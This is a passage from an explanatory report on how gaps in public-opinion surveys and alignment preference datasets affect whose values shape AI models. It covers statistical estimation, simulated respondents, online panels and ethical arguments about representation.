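The method requires counts of people with each combination of characteristics. Many census offices publish only separate totals for each characteristic, partly to protect privacy. If the district's census showed only that 50% of people are younger and 40% finished school, the estimate could be anywhere from 43% to 47%. Marbach proposes reporting this whole range instead of guessing the missing counts. In Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas with high and low support. The problem is worse where even the totals are out of date,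 as in DR Congo, which held its last full census in 1984.

MRP can work well when a survey has reached a population unevenly. *Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) vs. survey sample weighting* quotes a case study that found MRP generally more accurate and precise than weighting in large health surveys. But Buttice and Highton, whose summary Gelman (2013) published, found that its accuracy varied greatly in national samples of about 1,500 people. They added that it is hard to tell a good estimate from a bad one without the true figures.

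The characteristics used to adjust a sample can matter more than the adjustment method. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*, adding political variables improved accuracy more than demographics alone could. MRP needs a separate model for every question, which is a lot of work for a survey with 200 questions.

MRP accounts for differences between places by estimating an adjustment for each one from the people interviewed there. The fewer the interviews, the closer the adjustment is to zero, and with no interviews it can't be estimated at all. Researchers can add facts about the place, such as its income or past election results, but these help only if they predict opinion there as they do elsewhere.

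Gallup left Amhara out of its Ethiopian survey. If people there trusted the government 15 points less than Ethiopians of the same age and education elsewhere, an estimate based on age and education would miss all 15 points, even with more interviews in Addis Ababa.

PoliSciData's *MRP Reconstructs Country Means Well but Fails on Rankings and Ranges* summarises a test of MRP on small samples from Eurobarometer surveys, which compared the estimates with the full national samples. The method recovered countries' averages well but not their order or the distance between the highest and lowest, perhaps because of a similar pull towards the average. A method can therefore be accurate for most countries and still make them look too similar, much as the trained language models did.

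### Simulated respondents

Researchers can ask a language model to answer as thousands of imaginary people, each with a stated age, gender, education and so on. They then count the answers as if they came from a survey, instead of estimating percentages directly. This is cheap and fast, and its proposed uses include learning about groups that are hard to recruit (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*).

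Some results are encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites the study that started much of this work. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey, and correlations between the simulated and real answers ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) extends the approach to many countries, using models to estimate how willing people think others are to act on climate change.

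Predictions can also improve when a model learns from published statistics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained this way, without individual records. It identified the direction of differences between groups as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did and beat a statistical model on questions held out of training. The paper's author founded the company that sells a product based on the model and has not released the model.

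Most of the favourable evidence concerns averages for well-studied populations. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely validated synthetic persona panels outside English-speaking settings. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) found that simulated respondents reproduced broad patterns in Chile, but did not test whether accuracy varied by education or economic status. Real samples are often weakest on characteristics like these.

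Simulated people can also produce the right totals without resembling real people. Kumagae and Kaneko asked six models to answer 100 questions from the American sample of the World Values Survey. They then compared full sets of answers to measure how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to real respondents as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores are worse.

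| Source of the simulated answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 |
| The same models, adjusted to the real percentages for each question | 1.13–1.15 |
| Random answers drawn from the real percentages, one question at a time | 1.16 |
| A statistical model that also captures which answers go together | 1.04 |

Without adjustment, the language models did worse than a method that ignored all connections between a person's answers. Larger models and longer reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting matched the statistical model. The comparison favours the statistical methods because they used the real answers. But neither those methods nor the adjustment in the second row would be available for a population that has not been surveyed.

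Predicting individuals' answers is harder still. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked three models to answer 16 questions as 100 World Values Survey respondents would. The models chose the person's actual answer in 29% to 42% of cases, depending on the model, method and subject, only slightly better than chance. For half the questions, the models produced arguments for only one side, whatever the person's characteristics.

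Simulated respondents also are not drawn from a sampling frame and have no known chance of selection. Running the simulation 100,000 times instead of 1,000 would narrow the apparent margin of error, but it would only measure the model's answers more precisely.

### Why surveyed countries are an incomplete test

In the experiments above, researchers could test only countries whose survey answers they already had, because they needed those answers to score the predictions. The tests therefore cover only the kinds of places where surveys happen. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* uses countries selected partly because they had many World Values Survey respondents. The climate study's comparison regressions covered only the 112 countries with complete data.

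Models can probably predict survey answers more easily for surveyed countries than for unsurveyed ones, because surveyed countries tend to have more research, published polls and news in major languages that can enter a model's training text. *Specializing Large Language Models* treats Nigeria as "unseen" only because the study left it out of its own training data. The models could already have learned from Nigeria's earlier surveys.

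The climate researchers tried to limit this problem by showing national figures on their website only when a visitor selected them individually, which made it harder for a program to collect the full dataset. This reduces the chance that a model had memorised the answers, but the model could still have learned about the same countries from other polls.

The error formula for absent countries shows what is at stake. Suppose a share *w* of a population lives in countries without a survey, where the true average is *y*ₐ. If researchers fill the gap with a prediction *ŷ*ₐ, the error in the overall average is

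$$w\,(\hat{y}_a - y_a)$$

In the earlier example for sub-Saharan Africa, *w* was 0.65, *y*ₐ was 40%, and leaving out the absent countries gave an error of 6.5 points. A prediction of 44% would reduce the error to 2.6 points, but one of 52% would increase it to 7.8. Held-out countries show how large *ŷ* − *y* tends to be in places with surveys, but not how large it is elsewhere.

The same applies within countries. Accurate predictions of housed people's opinions in a held-out country do not establish that a model can predict those of homeless people there. Filling the gap with unlabelled predictions could make matters worse, because later users may mistake them for survey results.

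### A test with new fieldwork

A convincing test would need interviews in places that earlier surveys missed, with predictions fixed before anyone knew the results. DR Congo would be new to the World Values Survey, but Gallup has polled there, so models may already have some information about Congolese opinion. Areas and language groups that every major survey has left out would be a harder test.

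Before fieldwork begins, researchers would publish the exact model, prompts and predicted percentages, along with the score that would count as a failure. They would do the same for simpler methods, such as MRP or the average of neighbouring countries. If a language model predicts no better than the neighbours' average, there is little reason to use it. The fieldwork team would then interview a probability sample in the languages people speak at home.

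With 1,200 interviews, sampling error alone could easily produce differences of three or four points, so small prediction errors would mean little. A single success could also be luck. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still beat the other in five out of five places about 3% of the time. The comparison should include the spread of answers and results for smaller groups, since a model can predict the average well and still miss a minority's views.

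*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest existing design. It tested how well models fill in missing survey answers. One test used a German election survey from February to April 2025. The training data for gpt-oss-120b ended in June 2024, so the model could not have memorised the results. But Germany is one of the most surveyed countries in the world, and the model was filling in missing answers in a survey that researchers had already carried out.

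If the eighth wave of the World Values Survey includes countries that have never taken part, researchers could go further at little expense. They could use downloadable models whose training ended before the interviews, because the files cannot change afterwards. They would also need to publish their prompts before the answers are released. Otherwise, they could try many prompts against the answers and report the one that happened to fit.

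## Preference data collected directly for AI alignment

Since 2023, several AI developers and researchers have asked people directly how a chatbot should behave instead of relying on the value surveys. They mostly used online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to do surveys or other small tasks for pay. These projects reach a few countries that the value surveys miss. Within a country, however, they mainly reach people who are online, well educated and able to read English, so they probably miss more people than a household survey does.

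### Five projects

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) linked people's backgrounds to the chatbot answers they liked. Participants described themselves and their values, then usually held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about their values, and two had to be about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

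Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the American public draft one in 2023. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept only statements with enough support in both. This removed some of the most divisive questions, such as whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first.

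In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, explained their rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI wanted to find out where people disagreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is the largest of the five, with 233,319 comparisons. Participants chose the best of four answers, first to prepared prompts and then to their own (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Global Dialogues, by contrast, is a repeated survey of attitudes to AI. Hadfield describes its method as purposive sampling, in which the organisers pick participants to suit the study's aims instead of drawing them at random.

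| Project | Recruitment | People | Countries | Languages | Who could not take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Prolific, an online panel | 1,500 | 35 national samples | English | People offline, without English, under 18, or in countries with fewer than two eligible panel members |
| Collective Constitutional AI | PureSpectrum, a survey company | About 1,000 | United States | English | People offline, without English, under 18, outside the country, or unfamiliar with generative AI |
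| OpenAI's collective alignment | Not given | About 1,000 | 19 | English for reading, any language for explanations | People without English, outside the 19 countries, and probably those offline or under 18 |
| Community Alignment | Data-labelling platform | 3,603 | Brazil, France, India, Italy, United States | English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese | People offline, without some English, under 18, or outside the five countries |
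| Global Dialogues | Online purposive sampling | About 1,000 per wave | 50 to 70 | Not given | People offline, outside the recruited countries, and probably those under 18 |

Country counts can be misleading when they reflect where participants came from rather than where they live. The 75 countries often cited for PRISM are participants' countries of birth. OpenAI's participants came from more than 50 countries, including Syria and Malawi, but lived in only 19. A Syrian emigrant who reads English and does online tasks for pay may have quite different views from people who stayed in Syria.

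Preference data collected for alignment does include some people whom global value surveys miss. OpenAI's participants included people in South Africa, which was missing from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Online recruiters also don't need to find anyone at home, so students in dormitories, soldiers in barracks and lodgers whom a household survey overlooks can in principle take part. They can also recruit in dangerous regions without sending a team, provided people there have a working internet connection.

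Language coverage is much worse than in the World Values Survey. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, but all participants received their instructions in English. They also had to explain their choices in English so that the company managing them could check the quality. Zhang and colleagues accept that the results may not represent places where people speak no English.

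*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI's project, contains participants' criteria for answering nearly 1,000 prompts. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where few people read English. The full list of criteria for this prompt includes a request for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice. A shorter list, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, omits that request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

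### How online panels recruit

A panel company advertises for members, who register on its website and fill in a profile with details such as age, gender and country. When a researcher orders a sample, the company offers the task to members whose profiles match and stops when enough of them have finished. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, by United Nations estimates, so they could not register. Others never hear of the panel, can't read its website, live where the company does not operate, or give up on the task.

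Most of these obstacles are greater for people in villages and people with little schooling. Quotas for age and gender do not remove them. Either a graduate in Lagos or a farmer who left school at ten can fill a place in a quota for women aged 25 to 34, but the graduate is far more likely to be on the panel.

Global Dialogues balances men and women almost perfectly, but not urban and rural residents. The Collective Intelligence Project gives it a score of 0.63 on that split, which means the urban share is off by 37 percentage points. About 55% of the world's people lived in urban areas in 2018, the year of the comparison figures, so roughly 92% of participants were urban if the survey put everyone in one of the two groups.

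Community Alignment provides similar evidence for education. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 participants that was better balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the share who had a post-secondary qualification or had at least started a graduate degree.

| Country | All participants | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 74.1% | 73.2% |
| France | 77.4% | 78.7% |
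| India | 81.7% | 73.8% |
| Italy | 74.5% | 71.4% |
| United States | 77.1% | 76.5% |

Balancing the other characteristics made little difference except in India. In Brazil's 2022 census, only about 18% of people aged 25 and over had completed higher education. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the researchers wanted participants who resembled each country's users of generative AI, not its whole population. They also hoped to match those users' education but found it the hardest characteristic to balance. The English requirement may have made this harder.

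Older people were also hard to include because many participants over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and some finished late or not at all. People aged 55 and over made up 4% of the Indian participants and 12% of the American ones. In India, 69% of participants were men.

A sample with an education quota can still be unrepresentative in other ways. Zhang and colleagues also commissioned the polling company YouGov to run a separate survey of 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. YouGov matched its samples to the population by age, gender, education and region. In India, half the participants chose to answer in English, although only about one in ten Indians reported speaking it in the 2011 census. Hindi was the only alternative, which would have pushed some southern Indians towards English. Even so, the sample must have contained a far larger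 share of English speakers than the population does.

Anthropic aimed for a mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions that matched American adults, but narrowed its sample further by accepting only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In trials without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the results more usable but excluded people who might be affected by AI without following the subject. In PRISM, by contrast, 10% of participants were not familiar with language models at all.

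### Opinions missing from the answer options

A project can recruit the right people and still miss their opinions if none of the answers they choose from reflects those opinions. For example, a religious person might ask a chatbot for comfort after a death and want it to mention their faith. If all four answers they can choose from are secular, their choice shows only which secular answer they prefer.

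Zhang and colleagues tested how often models' answers reflect different values, using two dimensions that researchers had derived from World Values Survey data. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, with secular ones. The second contrasts a focus on economic and physical security with a focus on self-expression. They gave 21 models everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

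The missing options also limit what a model can learn. In one experiment, researchers had an AI judge pick the most traditional answer from each of PRISM's original sets, then trained two models on these choices. The judge found the models more traditional than they had been before this training in 53% to 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the more varied answers raised this to between 70% and 83%. Because the judge stood in for human participants, the experiment does not show what PRISM's participants wanted, but it suggests that recruiting more traditional people would have achieved little with those answer options.

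### Why ask people about AI directly

The best argument for collecting new data is that opinions about life are different from opinions about chatbots. The World Values Survey has a question about whether God is important in a person's life, but not about whether a chatbot should bring up God. A model could match a country's answers to the first question and still behave in ways that people there dislike.

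The YouGov survey supports this argument. Participants chose their favorite of four answers, three written to reflect different values and one a model's default. Their choices varied widely within each country, but the two contrasts from the World Values Survey did not explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If countries differ little on such prompts, leaving a country out does little harm.

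That conclusion would be premature, because the survey covered only five countries, none in Africa. It also found one large national difference, with Americans choosing the model's default answer 61% of the time, compared with 45% for Brazilians and 35% for Indians. The default answers therefore suited Americans best, as they did in many of the audits based on value surveys.

Online projects are also fast. Kirk and colleagues collected all of PRISM's data in a month, and the first round of Community Alignment took less than four weeks. A national team for the World Values Survey can finish its interviews in a few months, but a full wave takes years. Speed matters because companies replace their models often, and people's expectations may change as they use the models. Global Dialogues has reached its eighth wave, which had 904 participants.

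### Small samples in each country

Collecting data quickly from many countries leaves very few participants in each. The table shows the average number of participants per country and the margin of error for a result near 50%, calculated as if they were a random sample.

| Project | Average participants per country | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, wave 7 | 16 | 25 |
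| PRISM, outside the UK and US | 27 | 19 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, outside the US | 37 | 16 |
| Community Alignment | 721 | 4 |
| World Values Survey | 1,200 | 3 |

A sample of 16 people could easily show 70% in favour in a country where opinion is evenly divided. Global Dialogues can describe broad patterns across all its participants, but it can't provide a usable alignment target for most countries. Community Alignment has enough participants for national results, but its margin of error doesn't include the error from its bias towards educated English speakers, which may be much larger.

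Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of small samples. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their British and American participants and let each group pick its favourite model. Then they measured how much the wider sample liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly.

Groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Models chosen by groups of 100 white people were slightly more satisfying on average across the whole population than those chosen by mixed groups, but less satisfying for people who were not white. A project that judges its sample by average satisfaction could therefore overlook harm to a minority. Even the most popular model in the American sample was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when compared with up to three others.

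Some of the regional differences in PRISM's model rankings could be due to chance. One model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among Asian participants, but even random groups of 100 people produced unstable rankings.

### Which deployed models the data shaped

Anthropic states in *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with the models in March 2024, that it added a principle from its public exercise to Claude's constitution. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and Anthropic credits it with reducing stereotypes in the model's answers. The company had already published most of the other principles in May 2023.

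Anthropic used the public's full constitution only to train a small experimental model, which it compared with a similar model trained on the company's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, and users found the two models equally helpful and harmless. On a test based on Pew's American surveys, both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, so public input did not remove the political tilt.

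Anthropic also used feedback from hired workers for Claude 3, and it has published some of the feedback used to fine-tune Claude. Zhang and colleagues count only 115 people behind the published dataset, and all of its comparisons are in English. The public exercise had about nine times as many participants, but they contributed one principle.

OpenAI used its participants' answers to revise the Model Spec. It first compared their rankings with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which it had told to apply the Spec, and found about 80% agreement. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

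OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the spec a "north star" within the company, so the changes have probably influenced later models. But any influence is indirect, because staff decide which public preferences become rules. OpenAI has not linked the participants' rankings to the training of a particular model.

Hitzig and colleagues used the same participants' criteria to test models rather than train them. They scored five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and all satisfied more than half of the criteria by weight or number. An internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. To check the scores, the researchers asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank fresh answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria predict an individual's choice only modestly better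 than chance.

The other data have mainly served research. Kirk and colleagues released their dataset for anyone to use, as did Zhang and colleagues. *PRISM-X* (2026) used PRISM to study how to adapt models to individual users. This work is experimental and does not establish that any company trained a product on the data.

Anthropic's account of Claude 3 and OpenAI's accounts of its public input don't mention training a deployed model on national survey answers. Anthropic lists its training data only in broad categories, including public web pages and private data from other companies. The web pages may include published survey results, but that would not make those results a chosen alignment target. The World Values Survey also bans commercial use of its wave 7 data, which gives companies a reason not to train on the data file itself.

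## Ethical arguments about whose absence matters

An alignment target based on an incomplete survey can be inaccurate, unfair to the people it leaves out, or both. Leaving people out can be unfair even if their answers would not have changed the target, just as turning a voter away is unfair even if her vote would not have changed the result.

### From absence to unfairness

The case against an incomplete target has four premises:

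1. Developers present the target as the values of everyone their system affects.
2. Some of these people are absent from the data.
3. Their values differ from other people's in ways that would change the target.
4. Leaving people out without a good enough reason is unfair.

If absent people hold the same values as everyone else, the target is accurate, but it may still be unfair.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that standard accounts of alignment aim at "the values of humanity". Weidinger and Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023) that everyone AI affects should have a say in the principles that govern it. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the idea to the Roman private law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all".

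But being affected by a decision often gives a person no right to make it. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) repeats Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who care deeply about whom someone marries but have no say in it. If millions of people depend on a company's chatbot, the company has only a weak claim that the chatbot's behaviour is likewise its own business. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its developers coerce the user only if she can't easily use another assistant or buy the meat herself. The claim to a say is therefore strongest where one model dominates, or where all the available models have the same values.

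Valentini also finds it plausible that decision-makers should often consider the interests of people who have no vote. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, because developers cannot consider interests they know nothing about.

AI can affect people who never use it, so the absence of some people from surveys may matter even if they are among the billions who are offline. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. They may want to arrive quickly, while everyone else bears the pollution.

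Another objection is that similar people already stand in for the absent ones, as other Ethiopians did for the people of Amhara. But survey analysts choose these stand-ins by age and gender, whereas someone voting by proxy ordinarily chooses a person she trusts.

The premise that absent people hold different values is the weakest, because hardly anyone has compared their opinions with other people's. Defenders can reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever uses the data, because the people left out cannot show that they differ. That reply seems right for questions related to why they are absent, such as trust in the army in a war zone, but less convincing for others.

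Survey teams usually have good reasons for leaving places out, and nobody should send interviewers into a war zone to improve a dataset. But those reasons do not automatically excuse the developer, who is in no danger and can describe the alignment target as covering only the places surveyed.

Some reasons for leaving people out of a survey are better than others. One test is whether the organisers could decently give the reason to the person they left out. "Our interviewers might have been killed" passes. "Your village has only 40 households" is much weaker, because the survey team could have included the village. This test fits Gabriel and Keeling's view in *A Matter of Principle?* that alignment is a matter of treating people's claims fairly.

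### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum identifies three choices in turning many people's values into a single target: standing (whose values count), measurement (how designers find out what those values are), and aggregation (how they combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because any procedure for deciding who counts must start with somebody's values. For example, women in the United States gained the vote only after men had voted to give it to them.

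When developers use survey data, the sampling frame determines whose values count. New Zealand's World Values Survey team used the electoral roll, which is open to citizens and permanent residents but not to people on temporary visas. The team needed a good list of names and addresses and was not deciding whose values should shape a chatbot. AI researchers who later download the answers may never read the document that describes the list. Both groups made sensible choices for their own purposes, but the result excludes workers on temporary visas without anyone having decided that their values shouldn't count.

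Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, note that alignment methods often combine people's views implicitly or indirectly. That leaves room for abuse. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias an AI system that follows those values. A government that closes a region to pollsters, as Tajikistan's did, could bias such a system in a similar way without intending to.

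How designers measure people's values can change the result even when everyone has standing. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. If designers record how she drives, her car will speed, but if they ask how she thinks she should drive, it will save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing.

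Aggregation has a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer policy A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever policy wins, most people would rather have one of the others. If a survey misses the third who prefer C to B, this cycle disappears from the results. Everyone who remains prefers B to C, and the other two contests are ties. The coverage gap makes opinion look more orderly than it is, and no method of combining the remaining answers can reveal the mistake.

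### Counting people or counting countries

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people in India and 1,000 in Singapore whether a chatbot should tell parents what their teenage children ask it, and 450 of the Indians and 650 of the Singaporeans say yes. India has about 1.45 billion people, and Singapore has about 6 million.

| Rule | India's weight | Singapore's weight | Yes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
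| Countries count equally | 50% | 50% | 55.0% | Yes |
| People count equally | 99.6% | 0.4% | 45.1% | No |
| Weights based on the square root of population | 94.0% | 6.0% | 46.2% | No |

Assuming simple random samples, the margin of error is about two percentage points with countries weighted equally and about three with people weighted equally, so chance does not explain the opposite majorities. A developer who pools the 2,000 interviews also gets 55%, even without intending to weight the countries equally.

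The case for counting people equally is that an Indian's opinion matters as much as a Singaporean's. But under that rule, Singapore could decide the outcome only if Indian opinion were within about 0.2 points of an even split. Baum points out that strict one-person-one-vote can let a majority override a minority's interests, and that the US Senate has two members per state to protect small states. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, leaves open whether a vote on AI principles should represent individuals or states.

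Giving every country equal weight protects only minorities that have their own country. India's 2011 census recorded about seven million Santali speakers, more than the population of Singapore. If India and Singapore were the only two countries and were weighted equally, Singaporeans would get half of the total weight, while Santali speakers would get no separate protection.

Neither rule is neutral. Hadfield acknowledges that scoring surveys against the world's population is a normative choice and allows researchers to use other weights, such as vulnerability to climate change in a survey on climate adaptation. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* similarly argues that if individuals deserve a say because a decision affects their interests, it is not obvious that they should all have an equal say. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) suggests that developers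 could choose raters from the people a harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by letting a model behave differently in each country, but they still need a single answer for the model's default behaviour and for users whose location they do not know.

### Children, migrants and stateless people

Children are more than a quarter of humanity, so leaving them out requires a good reason. The usual reason is that they lack competence. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, describes competence as one of several problems about who should take part in a democracy. This reason clearly rules out toddlers but is less persuasive for 16-year-olds, whom the World Values Survey includes in countries where they can vote.

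Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter greatly if their parents have standing, because parents invest so much in their children's success. But parents sometimes have their own stake in the question. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. Surveying only adults about physical punishment includes the people who inflict it but leaves out the children who suffer it. Survey teams could interview teenagers directly, and someone other than a parent could speak for younger children.

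Citizenship may be a fair condition for voting in a national election, but it is a poor one for inclusion in a survey that shapes an AI system. A Bangladeshi worker in Riyadh has to obey Saudi law and may use the same chatbot as a Saudi. Developers could reasonably want a model for Saudi Arabia to reflect the country's lasting culture, since many migrants will eventually leave, but they should then call the target "Saudi citizens". About 42% of the population is foreign, so if 60% of citizens and 30% of foreigners agreed with a statement, a majority of citizens would support it but only 47% of residents would.

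The UN refugee agency counts about 4.4 million stateless people, and the true number is probably much higher. They are still too few to change a global average much, so the case for including them is mainly about fairness. Their situation also exposes a weakness in organizing surveys by country. A stateless person is not a citizen of any country, so she is counted only if survey teams define a country's population by residence. Even then, if the sample is drawn from a register, she may lack the papers needed to appear on it.

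### Whether a survey average should be a target at all

Gabriel rejects the assumption behind the argument so far, that a complete survey would make a good target. Developers cannot work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken, as they were about many past injustices that seemed acceptable at the time.

Better survey coverage can prevent some injustices in an alignment target, but not all. A survey of only the free people in a slave society could have produced a precise target that defended slavery. Including enslaved people would have helped in Jamaica, where they were the great majority. It might not have helped in the American South, where they were about a third of the population in 1860.

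Kazeev and Phan argue that fuller coverage could make an alignment target worse. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. They also cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to raise a child properly. A model that faithfully represented such opinions would endorse practices that its developers publicly condemn.

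Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The two billion includes people in those countries who disagree with the majority. Kazeev and Phan report that about nine in ten World Values Survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but this describes a practice that many respondents may resent. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, which an obliging AI could help to entrench.

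People also often answer surveys in seconds, without discussing the question or hearing the other side, so their answers are not carefully considered judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from deeper values and reasons. Preferences change as people learn and reflect, and they can adapt to oppressive conditions. An answer is therefore evidence of what matters, and should not be the alignment target. For example, if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, giving every rater equal weight builds that failure into the model. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

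There is a serious mathematical case for adding up preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before criticising it. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that everyone chooses consistently under uncertainty, and that society prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. If an AI system has to meet the same conditions, the value it gives to an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x)$$

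Here *U*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of the outcome to person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which person she will turn out to be, and who should therefore give each possibility the same probability. Leaving a person out of the data, with nobody standing in for them, gives them a weight of zero, as if the chooser could be certain of not becoming that person. Harsanyi's argument therefore counts against coverage gaps.

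Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people cannot always rank their options, and that comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires a further moral argument. Survey answers make this comparison harder, because "somewhat agree" may express a stronger feeling in one person than in another.

Another defence appeals to the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a very large majority is almost certain to be right. But if each is right 40% of the time, a very large majority is almost certain to be wrong. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum add that the theorem requires a correct answer to exist, which is disputed in ethics. Even if the defence worked, it would make coverage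 gaps less important, because a few thousand good judges from anywhere would be enough.

Critics of survey averages still need some other way to choose a target. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and he considers three routes:

- **Overlapping consensus:** people accept the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights.
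- **Veil of ignorance:** people ask which principles they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society.
- **Social choice:** people combine their views fairly, or settle on principles through voting and discussion.

Each route has difficulties. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum observe that a democratic procedure needs rules, which somebody has to justify before the procedure can justify anything else. And people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide an AI system.

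Kazeev and Phan instead propose a fixed minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They admit that this minimum comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part of it can be tested by evidence other than popularity. Above the minimum, they want models to adapt to legitimate differences, such as how much people rely on their families in old age.

The objection to survey averages is convincing for questions of basic rights. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that simple surveys and weighted votes cannot justify restricting such rights. The objection is much less convincing for manners, customs and reasonable trade-offs, where a good answer depends in large part on what people want. Coverage still matters for these questions, because a developer with no data on a group may guess wrong about, for example, how its members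 treat their elderly parents.

### Surveys as a check

If developers choose principles by other means, they can still use surveys to check whether people accept them. Omitting a small minority then matters more, because its answers would barely change an average, but its rejection of a principle would disprove the claim that every group accepts that principle.

A check for harm also depends on surveying the people a model could harm. A developer whose model will help to allocate shelter beds needs to hear from enough homeless people to report their answers separately. Oversampling Singaporeans does little damage if the aim is to find out whether anyone objects. Exact proportions do matter when a user asks what Nigerians think about a subject, because the model should then report their opinions accurately, whatever its own principles.

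Written principles can have coverage gaps too. Gabriel cites a review that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy, across 84 AI ethics documents. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Checking the principles against the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which also covers little of sub-Saharan Africa, would miss many of the same people.

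### People who refuse

Some people are absent because they do not want to take part. Gabriel's ideal process would include the opinions of "all who are willing to cooperate", which leaves open what developers owe to everyone else.

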